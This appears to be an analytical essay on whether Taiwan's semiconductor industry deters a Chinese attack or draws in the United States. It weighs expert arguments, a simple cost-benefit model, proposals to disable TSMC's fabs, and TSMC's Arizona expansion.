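In Addison's 2000 article, what restrained China was largely the threat of foreign intervention, because nearly all the losses he listed were American, Japanese or European. His 2009 documentary, *Silicon Shield: Two Chinas, One World*, put more weight on China's own losses. According to a review in the Taipei Times, the film argued that the Chinese and Taiwanese economies had become so intertwined that an attack would be economic suicide for China. Andy Grove of Intel called the situation "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

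TSMC's leaders have made the newer argument. In 2022 its chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides, the Taipei Times reported. He thought this would deter China. The founder, Morris Chang, was more cautious, telling an American interviewer that war would destroy everything and that China might refrain from attacking if it cared about economic well-being, according to PTS's *Morris Chang Talks With CBS 60 Minutes*.

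Either claim could be true without the other. China might hold off from attacking because its own factories need Taiwan's chips, even if it were sure that the United States would not intervene. It might also not care about the chips but still fear that the United States would send a fleet to protect them.

### When would an attack pay?

The restraint claim assumes that China's leaders compare what they would gain with what they would lose. If they do, an attack makes sense to them only if

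p(V + qw) − K − D > the value of waiting.

p is the chance that China conquers Taiwan, and V is the political value its leaders place on ruling it. w is the value of the fabs in working order, and q is the chance that captured fabs would work. K is the harm to China from the war, including sanctions and any fighting with the United States, and D is the harm from losing chip supply. China gains only if it wins, so p multiplies V and w, but China suffers K and D either way. The value of waiting includes the chance of getting Taiwan later with smaller losses, such as through a deal with a friendlier government in Taipei.

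Nobody can measure these quantities, but invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose p is 0.6, V is 100, w is 10, q is 0.1, K is 50, D is 5 and waiting is worth 10. Attacking is then worth 0.6 × 101 − 55 = 5.6, less than waiting, so China waits. The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

| Case | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.6 | 10 | No |
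| China would lose no chips (D = 0) | 10.6 | 10 | Yes |
| Captured fabs would certainly work (q = 1) | 11 | 10 | Yes |
| Taiwan is worth more to China (V = 150) | 35.6 | 10 | Yes |
| An invasion is likelier to fail (p = 0.5), and D = 0 | 0.5 | 10 | No |
| Waiting is worth less | 5.6 | 5 | Yes |

In the starting case, the chips deter China from attacking, even though D is only a twentieth of V. If Taiwan is worth 150 to China, it attacks despite losing the chips. If an invasion is more likely to fail, China does not attack even when it has no chips to lose. The chips therefore change China's decision only when the other considerations are nearly balanced.

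### Does Beijing weigh costs this way?

Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, rejects the idea that Taiwan's chips deter an attack. "I don't think that there is such a thing as a silicon shield," he told an audience in Taipei in January 2023, according to the Taipei Times. In his view, leaders trained in a Leninist dictatorship do not share the logic of people in democratic societies.

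The Communist Party has accepted enormous economic damage before. Courtney Donovan Smith, a columnist for Taiwan News, lists the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, which killed tens of millions of people, and more recently Xi Jinping's attacks on technology companies and private tutoring. He also mentions the "zero Covid" lockdowns, which were still going on when he wrote. The government abandoned that policy in December 2022, after street protests and a sharp economic slowdown, so the example now also shows that its tolerance for economic damage had a limit.

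Xi's comments on supply chains also fit the restraint claim. In 2020 he called for foreign companies to depend more on China, to give it "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against anyone who cut off its supplies. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), a book chapter by Pottinger himself, includes the quotation. Xi presumably understands that China's own dependence could deter him in the same way.

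Another objection is that, even if the inequality is right, V is too large for chips to matter. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit, and that Xi has tied his personal legacy to it. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued in 2022 that if the loss of chips can deter China, China will wait until it can make its own and then attack. It also argued that if China is willing to accept the much greater losses of fighting the United States, the loss of chips will not stop it.

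Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, has the best answer to the second half of the dilemma. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), he agrees that China wanted Taiwan long before chips existed. Yet China has not invaded in 75 years. He attributes this to the costs outweighing the benefits, and the chip industry has been part of that calculation for the past 25 years. A cost much smaller than the others can still change the decision, as D does in the starting case above.

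His argument shows that the likely damage from a war has helped keep the peace, but not that the possible loss of Taiwan's chips has. China's weak navy and the American fleet could explain the peace on their own. The first half of the dilemma also stands, because any protection the chips provide would end once China could make its own. Even so, several more years of peace would be valuable to Taiwan, which could use them to arm itself and store fuel.

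Another weakness of the restraint claim is that D and K overlap. Smith points out that sanctions would idle much of Chinese manufacturing even if Taiwan's chips kept coming. A phone factory in Shenzhen that has already lost its export orders loses nothing more when the processors stop arriving. China's own chip plants would also lose their foreign supplies, which Smith thinks might hurt more than losing Taiwan's chips.

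Losing Taiwan's chips would add least to China's other losses in an all-out war, because sanctions and fighting would close many factories anyway. It would add more in a blockade, which could shut down the fabs by cutting off fuel while much of China's other trade continued. In a quarantine that lets compliant ships through, the fabs would keep running and China may lose no chips. Fear of losing the chips should therefore deter a blockade most, an invasion less and a quarantine very little.

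### Are the fabs a prize?

If China could capture and run TSMC's plants, the chip industry would be a reason to attack, and some people in China talk as if it were. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Chen Wenling, chief economist of a research group under China's main economic planning agency, told a Beijing forum on 30 May 2022 that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. McKinney also quotes a popular columnist, Chen Feng, who called Taiwan's chip industry a potential "springboard" for China's economic transformation. Pottinger says he has seen nationalist speakers cite the industry as a reason to invade.

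These remarks show that w is above zero for some influential people, but none of them decides on war. Chen's proposal was also conditional, since she described TSMC as a remedy for a China that had already been cut off. China would then have few chips left to lose and more to gain by taking a fab, so severe sanctions in peacetime would both reduce D and raise w.

Chen wanted China to use Taiwan's chip industry, but she also wanted to keep it out of American hands, a motive the shorter news reports left out. She said that TSMC was hurrying to build six plants in the United States and that China "absolutely cannot" let the transfer succeed, according to a longer translation in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*. State media still complain about the transfer, as in People's Daily Online's *U.S. pressure threatens Taiwan's chip industry* (2026).

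Hsiao doubts that China wants to seize TSMC's fabs. If it did, she argues, its regulators would not be considering a ban on foreign foundries. But if China expected a war to stop the fabs for years, it would want its companies to find other suppliers first, even if it hoped to run the fabs later.

The best reason to discount the fabs as a prize is that China probably could not run them after capturing them. Defense Priorities argues that China could not keep them going without machines, parts and chemicals from the United States and its allies. It cites an industry study that found at least 50 bottlenecks in the supply chain, most of them in those countries. A US congressional commission concluded in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment, and that repairs could take months or years. China would also need TSMC's engineers, who might flee or refuse to work.

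In *The Chain of Peace*, Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten (2026) go further and argue that this dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan. They compare the industry to a testudo, the formation in which Roman soldiers overlapped their shields. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, China would have good reason to invade, seize the plants and jump to the technological frontier.

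McKinney is less sure that q would stay low. He expects Chinese engineers to get captured plants working well enough eventually, since they have done more with older lithography machines than many experts thought possible. He therefore wants a credible threat to disable the plants' machines. Both views could be right over different periods, because q might be near zero in the first year of an occupation and much higher after ten. But by then the plants would no longer be at the leading edge, so w would have fallen.

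### How export controls change the calculation

The size of D depends on what China still buys from Taiwan, and published estimates disagree. Asia Times puts Taiwan's share of China's chips at about a third. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?* says that China relies on Taiwan for up to 60% of its chip imports. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) estimated that Chinese companies could make about 6% of the chips their electronics industry needed, and that TSMC supplied 70% of the shortfall. The 70% figure is hard to believe, because China also imports a lot of memory from South Korea and TSMC is not a major memory producer.

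Most of this trade is in chips for phones, computers, cars and appliances. American export controls already block most of the AI chips that TSMC could otherwise make for Chinese customers, so China has fewer of those to lose in a war. McKinney thinks advocates of the controls have missed that this weakens deterrence by reducing the shock of a wartime cutoff. He adds that if China fails to replace the blocked chips, the controls could also encourage an attack by making the capture of Taiwan look like the only way to get ahead in computing.

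In November 2026, new American rules led TSMC to pause some deliveries of even ordinary chips to Chinese designers. China's proposed ban on foreign foundries would also reduce Chinese orders from TSMC. If Alibaba stops ordering chips from TSMC in peacetime, it will have no TSMC supply to lose in a war.

But China had started to reduce its dependence long before the main AI chip controls of 2022. Pottinger cites a 2014 government plan to meet 70% of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. He also counts about $310 billion in planned or promised subsidies, six times what the US Congress approved in 2022. Progress was slow for years. In 2020, Chinese firms made only 5.9% of the chips used in China, according to figures that Defense Priorities quotes, against an official target of 40%. The controls have given China another reason to hurry and made it easier for the government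 to persuade companies that preferred foreign chips to buy Chinese ones.

Pottinger's recommendation for the United States is nearly the opposite of McKinney's. He wants it to restrict the machines and components China could use to build its own chip industry, including equipment for nodes as old as 28nm, while still letting China buy most finished chips. China would then keep importing chips, and its leaders might be less confident that they could withstand a supply shock after attacking Taiwan. He can recommend this despite dismissing the silicon shield because he presents it as an addition to military deterrence.

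The two arguments concern different goods, so both can be right. A ban on selling chips to China reduces D at once, while a ban on selling chipmaking tools keeps D high for longer because it slows China's efforts to replace imports. The United States has imposed both bans since October 2022. As a result, China probably has little Taiwanese supply of AI chips left to lose but still depends heavily on Taiwan for more ordinary ones.

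Aidan Powers-Riggs and Sam Bresnick, two Washington researchers, point to a possible gain from war that the inequality leaves out. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that China might attack partly to cut off American AI companies' supply of Taiwanese chips and catch up. If A stands for the value of this denial, the condition becomes

p(V + qw) + A − K − D > the value of waiting.

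A is not multiplied by p because the fighting would probably stop the fabs even if the invasion failed. China could therefore gain something even from a war it lost, which weakens the argument that TSMC's importance keeps the peace.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think that China may believe it has limited time to act. Once TSMC's American plants can operate without Taiwan, an attack would do less harm to American AI. And if Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, waiting would look worse to them, as in the last row of the table.

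How large A is depends on what China's leaders believe. The United States would stay well ahead in AI computing power for the first year or two of a stoppage, so China could not expect a quick lead in hardware. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi expects human-level AI soon, and they think political motives will matter most. An opinion article in Townhall (2025) asserts that Beijing believes the United States depends on the chip supply chain more than China does. That belief would be correct for AI chips, but China would lose a larger share of its total economic output than the United States, according to published estimates.

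### Does trade prevent war?

The restraint claim is a special case of an old theory that countries avoid fighting their trading partners. Germany and Britain were among each other's best customers in 1914 and still went to war, so trade does not guarantee peace. Pham and Scholten add the recent example of Russia, which sold a great deal of oil and gas to Europe, invaded Ukraine anyway and found other buyers without too much disruption.

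They conclude from their own research that trade still reduces armed conflict, but that the kind of goods matters more than the amount. A country that sells $10 billion of ordinary steel has less protection than one that sells $1 billion of lithography optics, because buyers can get steel elsewhere. By this standard, advanced chips should deter war better than most goods.

The threat of losing a supply deters a country only if it still receives that supply. Dutch EUV machines are central to Pham and Scholten's account, but China already cannot buy them. If it attacked Taiwan, China would lose other supplies, such as older lithography machines, spare parts and servicing.

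The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a less comforting theory, which Pham and Scholten also discuss. He argues that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect to go on buying what they need, and becomes a reason to fight if they expect to lose access. The standard example is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in 1941. Japan then went to war and seized the oilfields of what is now Indonesia.

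Export controls on AI chips resemble the 1941 US oil embargo on Japan in that they lead China to expect less access in future. But Japan could pump oil from a captured field after some repairs, whereas China probably could not run a captured fab without foreign help. Copeland's theory therefore gives little reason to expect a war to obtain chips. It gives more reason to worry about a war to deny them to the United States, because that would not require working fabs.

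### Would the United States fight for chips?

American interest in Taiwan is older than the island's chip industry. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and the United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1955 until 1980. TSMC was founded in 1987. Julien Oeuillet, a journalist in Taiwan, argues in the Taipei Times that Taiwan's location would make it vital to the United States even if its economy were the size of Guam's. The early commitments show that the United States can care about Taiwan without chips, but chips may have added to its interest since.

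The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 supports a modest version of the intervention claim. It says Taiwan gets attention partly for its chips but mostly for its location, which offers access to the western Pacific and divides Northeast from Southeast Asia. It makes deterring a conflict over the island a priority. The administration was trying to move chip production to the United States, so it had some reason not to present Taiwan's fabs as permanently indispensable.

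Recent American presidents have not relied on chips when talking about defending Taiwan. Joe Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend it, and he usually referred to a commitment, although the United States has no treaty obligation. His staff said each time that policy had not changed. Donald Trump did bring up chips in a July 2024 interview, but to say that China would be reluctant to bomb the island for fear of losing the chip plants, as McKinney reports. In the same interview he complained that Taiwan had taken America's chip business and should pay for its own defence. As president he has declined to say what he would do.

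The comparison with Kuwait also fails once a war begins. Iraqi troops set more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells on fire as they retreated, and crews had put them all out by November 1991. Fabs are far more fragile than oil wells. An invasion would probably halt production before American forces arrived, and a long battle for the island could destroy the fabs. The chips therefore give Washington a strong reason to threaten intervention in advance but a weaker one to carry out the threat. Intervention would also be riskier than it was in Kuwait because China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons.

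Defense Priorities argues that even if losing Taiwan's chips would be too expensive for the United States, a war with China would cost far more. Bloomberg Economics' figures are consistent with this, showing the American economy losing about twice as much in a war as in a blockade. The case for acting to save the chips is strongest in a blockade, because the fabs may still be intact and a few successful convoys could get them running again.

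AI has increased America's stake in Taiwan. According to Hsiao, AMD's new Helios system, like Nvidia's systems, depends on several Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI went to TSMC for the first AI chip of its own. Liu, a political scientist in Taiwan, notes in *Beyond the Silicon Shield* that TSMC also makes chips for F-35 fighters and secure military communications. But Liu warns against treating the shield as a stable insurance policy, because other countries can rearrange their supply chains.

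Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities fears that the intervention claim could prove true and that chips might draw the United States into a war. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns that TSMC's enormous investment in Arizona may come to look like a bribe meant to secure American protection. Goldstein argues that guarding fabs in Taiwan cannot justify a war with a nuclear power that cares much more about the outcome. His view of what the United States should do is the opposite of Addison's.

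### What Americans tell pollsters

A president would find it hard to fight a major war without public support, though public opinion would not decide whether the United States defended Taiwan. The best experiment on chips, *Chips and democracy* (Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao, 2025), surveyed Americans during a severe chip shortage and again after supply had recovered, to test whether a country's democracy or its chip industry made people more willing to defend it. Advanced chip production raised support significantly during the shortage, but the effect shrank once chips were easier to get. Democracy had a more consistent effect. Support also rose when the country had built advanced chip plants in the United States.

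An attack on Taiwan would itself cause a chip shortage, so the survey results from the earlier shortage may be the better guide to a crisis. But those respondents were thinking about delayed cars and games consoles, not American casualties, and they answered before AI made the chips so valuable to the American economy.

Ordinary polls give conflicting answers. In a Reagan Institute survey from June 2025, 70% of Americans supported military action if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, CNA (2025) reported. Support rose to 78% when the pollsters offered reasons, according to Taiwan News. Taiwan's chip production persuaded 71% of respondents, while the security of American allies and the need to stand by friends each persuaded 70%, a difference too small to show that chips were more persuasive.

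A few months later, surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that Americans opposed sending troops to defend the island. The two results are compatible because "military action" could mean ships or air strikes rather than troops. Pew Research Center's *Testing survey questions about a hypothetical military conflict between China and Taiwan* (2023) set out to test such differences in wording. Answers may depend on who people think started the conflict and whether they think defending an ally means "boots on the ground".

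Support may also fall as people learn more. In an online experiment described in *Nonpartisans and Attitudes on Military Intervention* (2024), additional information about a conflict in the Taiwan Strait made nonpartisan Americans less willing to send forces. In a real crisis, the news would be full of such information, including the likely casualties.

### How could anyone tell that the shield works?

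The long peace is weak evidence that the shield works. Suppose the risk of an attack is 2% a year without the shield and 1% with it. The chance of no attack in the 26 years from Addison's article to 2026 is then 59% without the shield and 77% with it. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the shield works should now put it at about 57%. Another decade of peace would raise that only to about 59%.

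The crisis of 1995–96 does not settle the question either. Addison's documentary suggests that China did not invade because of the economic consequences. But Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president at the time, said in the film that China never meant to invade, and that Jiang was new to power and his generals wanted to send Taiwan a message. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, said that the silicon shield raised the stakes but was not an absolute deterrent. The film includes no Chinese officials, who would have known most about the decision.

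The best evidence that Taiwan's chips restrain Beijing would be a record of Chinese officials dropping or changing a planned operation because they expected to lose chip supplies. No such record is public. Chip supply is not among the three factors that US intelligence agencies, in their March 2026 assessment, expect Beijing to consider before using force. It could still matter indirectly by making American intervention more likely.

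China's behaviour offers some clues, but they are hard to interpret. Live-fire drills during its December 2025 exercises disrupted 941 flights in about ten hours, according to the Taipei Times. Most finished AI chips leave Taiwan by air, so Beijing was willing to interrupt the trade briefly. But a ten-hour delay does chip buyers very little harm, so the drills provide almost no evidence about whether China would accept a delay of ten months.

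Whether Taiwan's chips deter an attack matters partly because people act on the belief that they do. CBS found in 2022 that most Taiwanese did not expect an invasion soon, and many gave the chip industry as a reason. Defense Priorities thinks this confidence has contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending. If the chips are a weak deterrent and Taiwan neglects its army because it trusts them, an attack becomes more likely than if nobody had believed in the deterrent.

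China's chip policy may provide a better test. If regulators adopt the ban on foreign foundries and Chinese plants can fill the gap, China's dependence on Taiwan (D) will fall. If the restraint claim is right, pressure on Taiwan should then increase, especially the kind that could stop the fabs. An increase would not be enough to prove the claim, since Beijing might have imposed the ban because it was already preparing for a conflict, or its army might have improved in the meantime. But if several years passed with much less dependence on Taiwan, a stronger army and no increase in pressure, it would be hard to argue that fear of losing the chips had been holding China back.

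## Would a threat to disable the fabs make war less likely?

How much China could gain by invading Taiwan depends partly on whether captured fabs would work. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan promise that no invader would be able to use its fabs. The article appeared in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, and was the college's most downloaded paper of the year, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal.

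### The argument for the threat

McKinney and Harris believe that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy contacts told them that the PLA aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They argue that if Beijing no longer fears defeat, deterring it requires making it fear the consequences of victory. Their paper, "Broken Nest," takes its title from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs could stay whole under a broken nest.

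The part of the plan that concerns the fabs rests on three premises:

1. China's leaders value TSMC's plants, as a source of chips now and perhaps as a prize later.
2. Taiwan can make them believe that an invader will never get to use the plants.
3. That belief lowers what they expect to gain from an invasion.

McKinney and Harris don't claim that the threat would be enough by itself. They also want Taiwan to prepare for guerrilla war and aim missiles at China's own chip plants, and the United States to organise sanctions. Washington might even let Japan, South Korea and Australia develop nuclear weapons. The United States would also assure Beijing that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence, to make it easier for China to wait.

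McKinney and Harris treat the second premise as the hard one. Taiwan's leaders could announce the policy, and the United States could promise refuge to TSMC's engineers. They also suggest an automatic mechanism that would disable the fabs once an invasion was confirmed. They cite Sweden as a precedent, because it threatened to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never did, but Sweden also sold it ore for most of the war, so Germany had little need to seize the mines.

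### Denying a prize and punishing an invader

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that it would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the harm would outweigh the gains even if it succeeded. McKinney and Harris call their plan punishment because China would still conquer the island. But disabling the fabs would involve both denial and punishment. China would not gain working fabs, which by itself would leave it no worse off than before the war, and it would also lose the chips that Chinese factories now buy from TSMC.

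Most of that punishment would happen without any threat. An invasion would probably stop the fabs within hours, so Chinese factories would lose their supply whatever Taiwan had promised. Disabling the plants would only make the loss last longer. (Missile strikes on China's own fabs would be a punishment in the full sense, since they would destroy something China already has.)

How much the threat would deter China depends on how confident its leaders are that they could run captured fabs. In the invented example used earlier, waiting was worth 10 to them, and attacking was worth 11 if they were certain the fabs would work and 5 if they were certain the fabs would not. If they began certain that the fabs would work, a threat they believed would prevent the war. They would not have to believe it completely, because any chance above one in six that Taiwan would carry it out would bring the value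 of attacking below 10. But if they already gave captured fabs only a 10% chance of working, the threat would lower the value of attacking from 5.6 to 5, and they would have waited anyway.

Eric Chan of the US Air Force objected that the punishment is too small to matter beside the other losses from a war. The China specialist Roger Cliff partly agreed. In the Army War College podcast *Broken Nest*, Cliff (2022) pointed out that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy, and that a war would probably end that trade. He still thought the proposal had some merit, since any added loss can only help deter an attack. But he rejected its military premise and wanted the United States to focus on being able to defeat an invasion.

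### Would captured fabs run anyway?

Many people who know the industry think the threat is unnecessary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, based his 2022 warning about an invasion on the plants' constant need for outside help. According to van Gerven's *TSMC chairman*, he listed spare parts, chemicals, other materials and help diagnosing software problems. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, made the same point to legislators that October. Even if China owned TSMC, he said, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg", Taiwan News reported.

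In *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, David Sacks, an Asia specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the investor of the same name who advises President Trump), explains how Washington could make sure of this. He notes that three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, belong to a small group that makes irreplaceable machines for depositing thin layers of material and finding tiny defects. The US government could forbid them to support a captured plant, which then couldn't maintain its equipment, let alone keep up with competitors.

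McKinney replied in 2024 that such assurances are almost invitations to take TSMC. If the only obstacle is a lack of foreign support, Chinese leaders may hope that their engineers will eventually find a way around it.

China's leaders may also hope that foreign support for the fabs will return, which seems the more serious possibility. An embargo works only while several governments keep it up, and they would be cutting off their own supply of advanced chips. *Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024) warns that American allies, and powerful interests within the United States, might refuse to join what would amount to "an economic murder-suicide pact". Beijing could supply chips only to countries that sent parts and engineers. Captured fabs would be useless to China for as long as the embargo held, but nobody can guarantee that it would hold for ten years.

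The people who run the plants would be harder for China to replace than a shipment of chemicals. Collins and Erickson think that TSMC's staff might leave, sabotage equipment or stop making the extra effort that keeps output high, and that even a little of this "quiet quitting" could ruin production. Chinese rule would give the staff reasons to do these things, but it could also give them reasons to cooperate, such as pay or fear for their families. Collins and Erickson offer no evidence on how many would cooperate.

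### Who would bear the loss?

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, gave the best-known economic objection at a conference in May 2023. She said destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars within the first year and halt manufacturing everywhere. McKinney answers that an invasion would already have done enormous damage. He adds that her objection makes sense only if the world would keep buying advanced chips from an occupied Taiwan, which would mean accepting the conquest in return for semiconductors.

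Destroying the fabs would cause a greater loss than halting them, because they would have to be replaced rather than restarted. Collins and Erickson estimate that replacement production lines would take at least two to three years to build, and more realistically five. They prefer an embargo because it would stop production just as well and could be lifted, whereas destruction would "lock in the worst-case outcome". McKinney agrees that destruction would lock in that outcome, and says this is why the deterrent is strong.

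But the two sides assume different outcomes to the war. If China wins, destroying the fabs deprives Taiwan's friends only of chips they would have had to buy from Beijing. If the invasion fails, Taiwan and its friends will have lost an industry that could have been working again within months. McKinney and Harris can accept an automatic mechanism because they expect China to win, but the defenders won most runs of the 2022 CSIS wargame. A mechanism that acted as soon as an invasion was confirmed would destroy the fabs before anyone knew which outcome to expect.

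Another criticism, made in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, is that the island's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, so wrecking TSMC would help China. This seems a minor point, since the fighting would probably have stopped production already. Chips stockpiled before the war would be far more useful to Taiwan.

### Would China believe it?

A threat to destroy one's own property is hard to make believable. Before a war, Taiwan benefits if China expects the fabs to be lost. Once an invasion has begun, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would only ruin the industry Taiwan would need for its recovery. Chinese leaders can work this out in advance. Harris himself wrote in 2022, for Defense Priorities, that a deterrent's effect depends on how likely it is to be carried out as well as how severe it is.

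The automatic mechanism would address this problem by removing the decision. But a false alarm or a fault might destroy the plants in peacetime, a risk that any elected government would find hard to explain to voters. McKinney and Harris admit that the Taiwanese would have "grave concerns", but think that China would believe this threat more readily than an American threat to risk a war between great powers.

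Taiwan's government has rejected the idea. In October 2022, after a report that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said Taiwan's war games included no such evacuation. The following May, Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, suggested telling China that if it invaded, "we're going to blow up TSMC". Chiu replied that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate the bombing of any facility on the island, Taiwan News reported. Even if the government secretly has such a plan, a secret plan deters nobody, so these denials badly weaken the second premise.

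Others made remarks similar to Moulton's. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, compared destroying the fabs to Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet, which killed nearly 1,300 sailors only weeks after France had been Britain's ally. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later chose as the Pentagon's head of policy, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China have TSMC untouched.

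Chinese officials used such remarks to their advantage. In March 2023 the foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States was secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Sacks fears that this kind of talk persuades the Taiwanese that Washington sees them as a pawn, and makes them less willing to resist. McKinney blames a disinformation campaign that nearly always left out the condition that China would have to invade first. He also points out that the original proposal left the decision to Taiwan's leaders. The article did say that, but Moulton's "we" meant the United States, so China did not have to invent much. The plan needs Taiwan's consent, and it becomes harder to carry out each time an American politician implies that the United States would decide alone.

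### Switching the machines off from abroad

A less violent option became public in May 2024, when Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported that the two companies have ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invades. Unnamed sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could shut down its EUV machines remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

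McKinney sees several advantages in this. All the machines could stop at nearly the same time, and the plan would be less likely to be set off by accident. The threat is also more believable with ASML and the Dutch government involved, because neither would be destroying its own country's main industry while under attack. If the shut-off leaves the machines undamaged, ASML could presumably reverse it after a failed invasion, which would answer much of Flournoy's objection.

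However, the shut-off covers only EUV machines. TSMC needs these for the nodes used in today's leading AI chips, but not for the older nodes used to make chips for most carmakers. The shut-off would deny China leading-edge production but leave it many ordinary fabs, if China could keep them supplied.

It is also unclear who would give the order. The report named no decision-maker, and no government has published a procedure. ASML has the technical means, and TSMC has access to the machines' systems under joint service contracts, according to TechCentral's copy of the Bloomberg story. The Dutch government controls ASML's exports, and the United States has repeatedly pressed it to tighten those controls. The four would have somewhat different aims in a crisis. ASML would be disabling its largest EUV customer's machines, and the Netherlands would have to consider Chinese retaliation against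 its own trade. McKinney writes that the Dutch government has practised using the switch, but Bloomberg reported only that the government had simulated an invasion.

Timing makes the decision harder because, before invading, China might cut the fifteen fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet. Chinese vessels have already cut the two cables that serve Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, supposedly by accident. If Chinese forces also jammed radio signals, a shut-off command might never arrive. McKinney wrote in December 2024 that satellites could solve the problem, but that OneWeb, the network Taiwan was then acquiring, was easier to jam than Starlink because its satellites do not pass data to one another. To be safe, someone would have to send the command while the cables still worked, perhaps before any landing had begun. If no invasion followed, the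 command would have needlessly halted most of the world's production of AI chips.

Even if the machines missed the shutdown command, China might be able to use them only briefly. Bloomberg's sources said EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. For the same reason, the switch adds little as long as the embargo holds. It would be most useful if the embargo later collapsed and ASML still refused to turn the machines back on.

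### Coercion without an invasion

All these versions of the threat assume that Chinese troops are landing in Taiwan. A blockade or quarantine meant to force concessions from Taipei would not trigger them. Taiwan would gain nothing by disabling its own fabs in response, because that would add to the economic damage China was using to pressure it.

Collins and Erickson describe how China might obtain working fabs through a quarantine. If the United States hesitated, Taipei might accept a settlement that left the island nominally sovereign but gave Chinese state entities control of TSMC, with its plants and staff unharmed. They compare this to Nazi Germany's takeover of the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia shortly before the Second World War. As a safeguard, they suggest giving Taiwan's government a "golden share" in TSMC, with a veto over any buyer. This would stop a quiet purchase, but if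 China could force Taipei to negotiate, it could also force Taipei to give up the veto. A believable threat to disable the fabs in an invasion might make such a settlement more attractive to Beijing, because it would be the only way to get them intact.

The threat also fails to deter a leader who wants Taiwan for reasons other than its chips. Sacks argues that China would want the island just as much if it were poor and agrarian. Cliff thinks the value of unification to Beijing is almost entirely symbolic, since China can already trade with Taiwan and invest there. If China's leaders believed they were about to lose the island for good, he says, they would accept almost any harm to prevent it, and no outsider can calculate the limit.

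The threat could do harm if the leader it is meant to deter wants to deprive American AI companies of chips. Fighting would probably stop the fabs for a while anyway, but a promise to disable them permanently would assure that leader that the Americans could not get them back, even if the invasion failed.

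## How much leading-edge production is moving out of Taiwan?

Losing Taiwan's fabs would do less harm if fabs elsewhere could make the same chips. By December 2026, TSMC had one leading-edge fab running outside Taiwan, in Phoenix, Arizona. It makes 4nm chips, two generations behind the newest chips TSMC makes in Taiwan. TSMC is building more fabs beside it and has promised others without giving opening dates.

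### TSMC in Arizona

| Plant | Node | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3nm | Building complete, machines due in 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2nm and A16 | Under construction since 2025 | By the end of the decade |
| Fab 4 | 2nm and A16 | TSMC was seeking permits in January 2026 | No date |
| Fab 5 | 1.4nm, according to President Trump | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | No date |
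| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | TSMC was seeking permits in January 2026 | No date |
| Later fabs and packaging plants | 2nm and below (fabs) | Promised | No date |

A16 is a version of the 2nm process that suits large AI chips. Most of the dates come from two TSMC earnings calls, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

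Trump said at the December ceremony that Fab 5 would be the first plant to make 1.4nm chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). TSMC's schedule makes this unlikely. The company expects volume production at 1.4nm in 2028 and is already building a fab for it near Taichung, in central Taiwan. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. At that pace, Fab 5 would be ready between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

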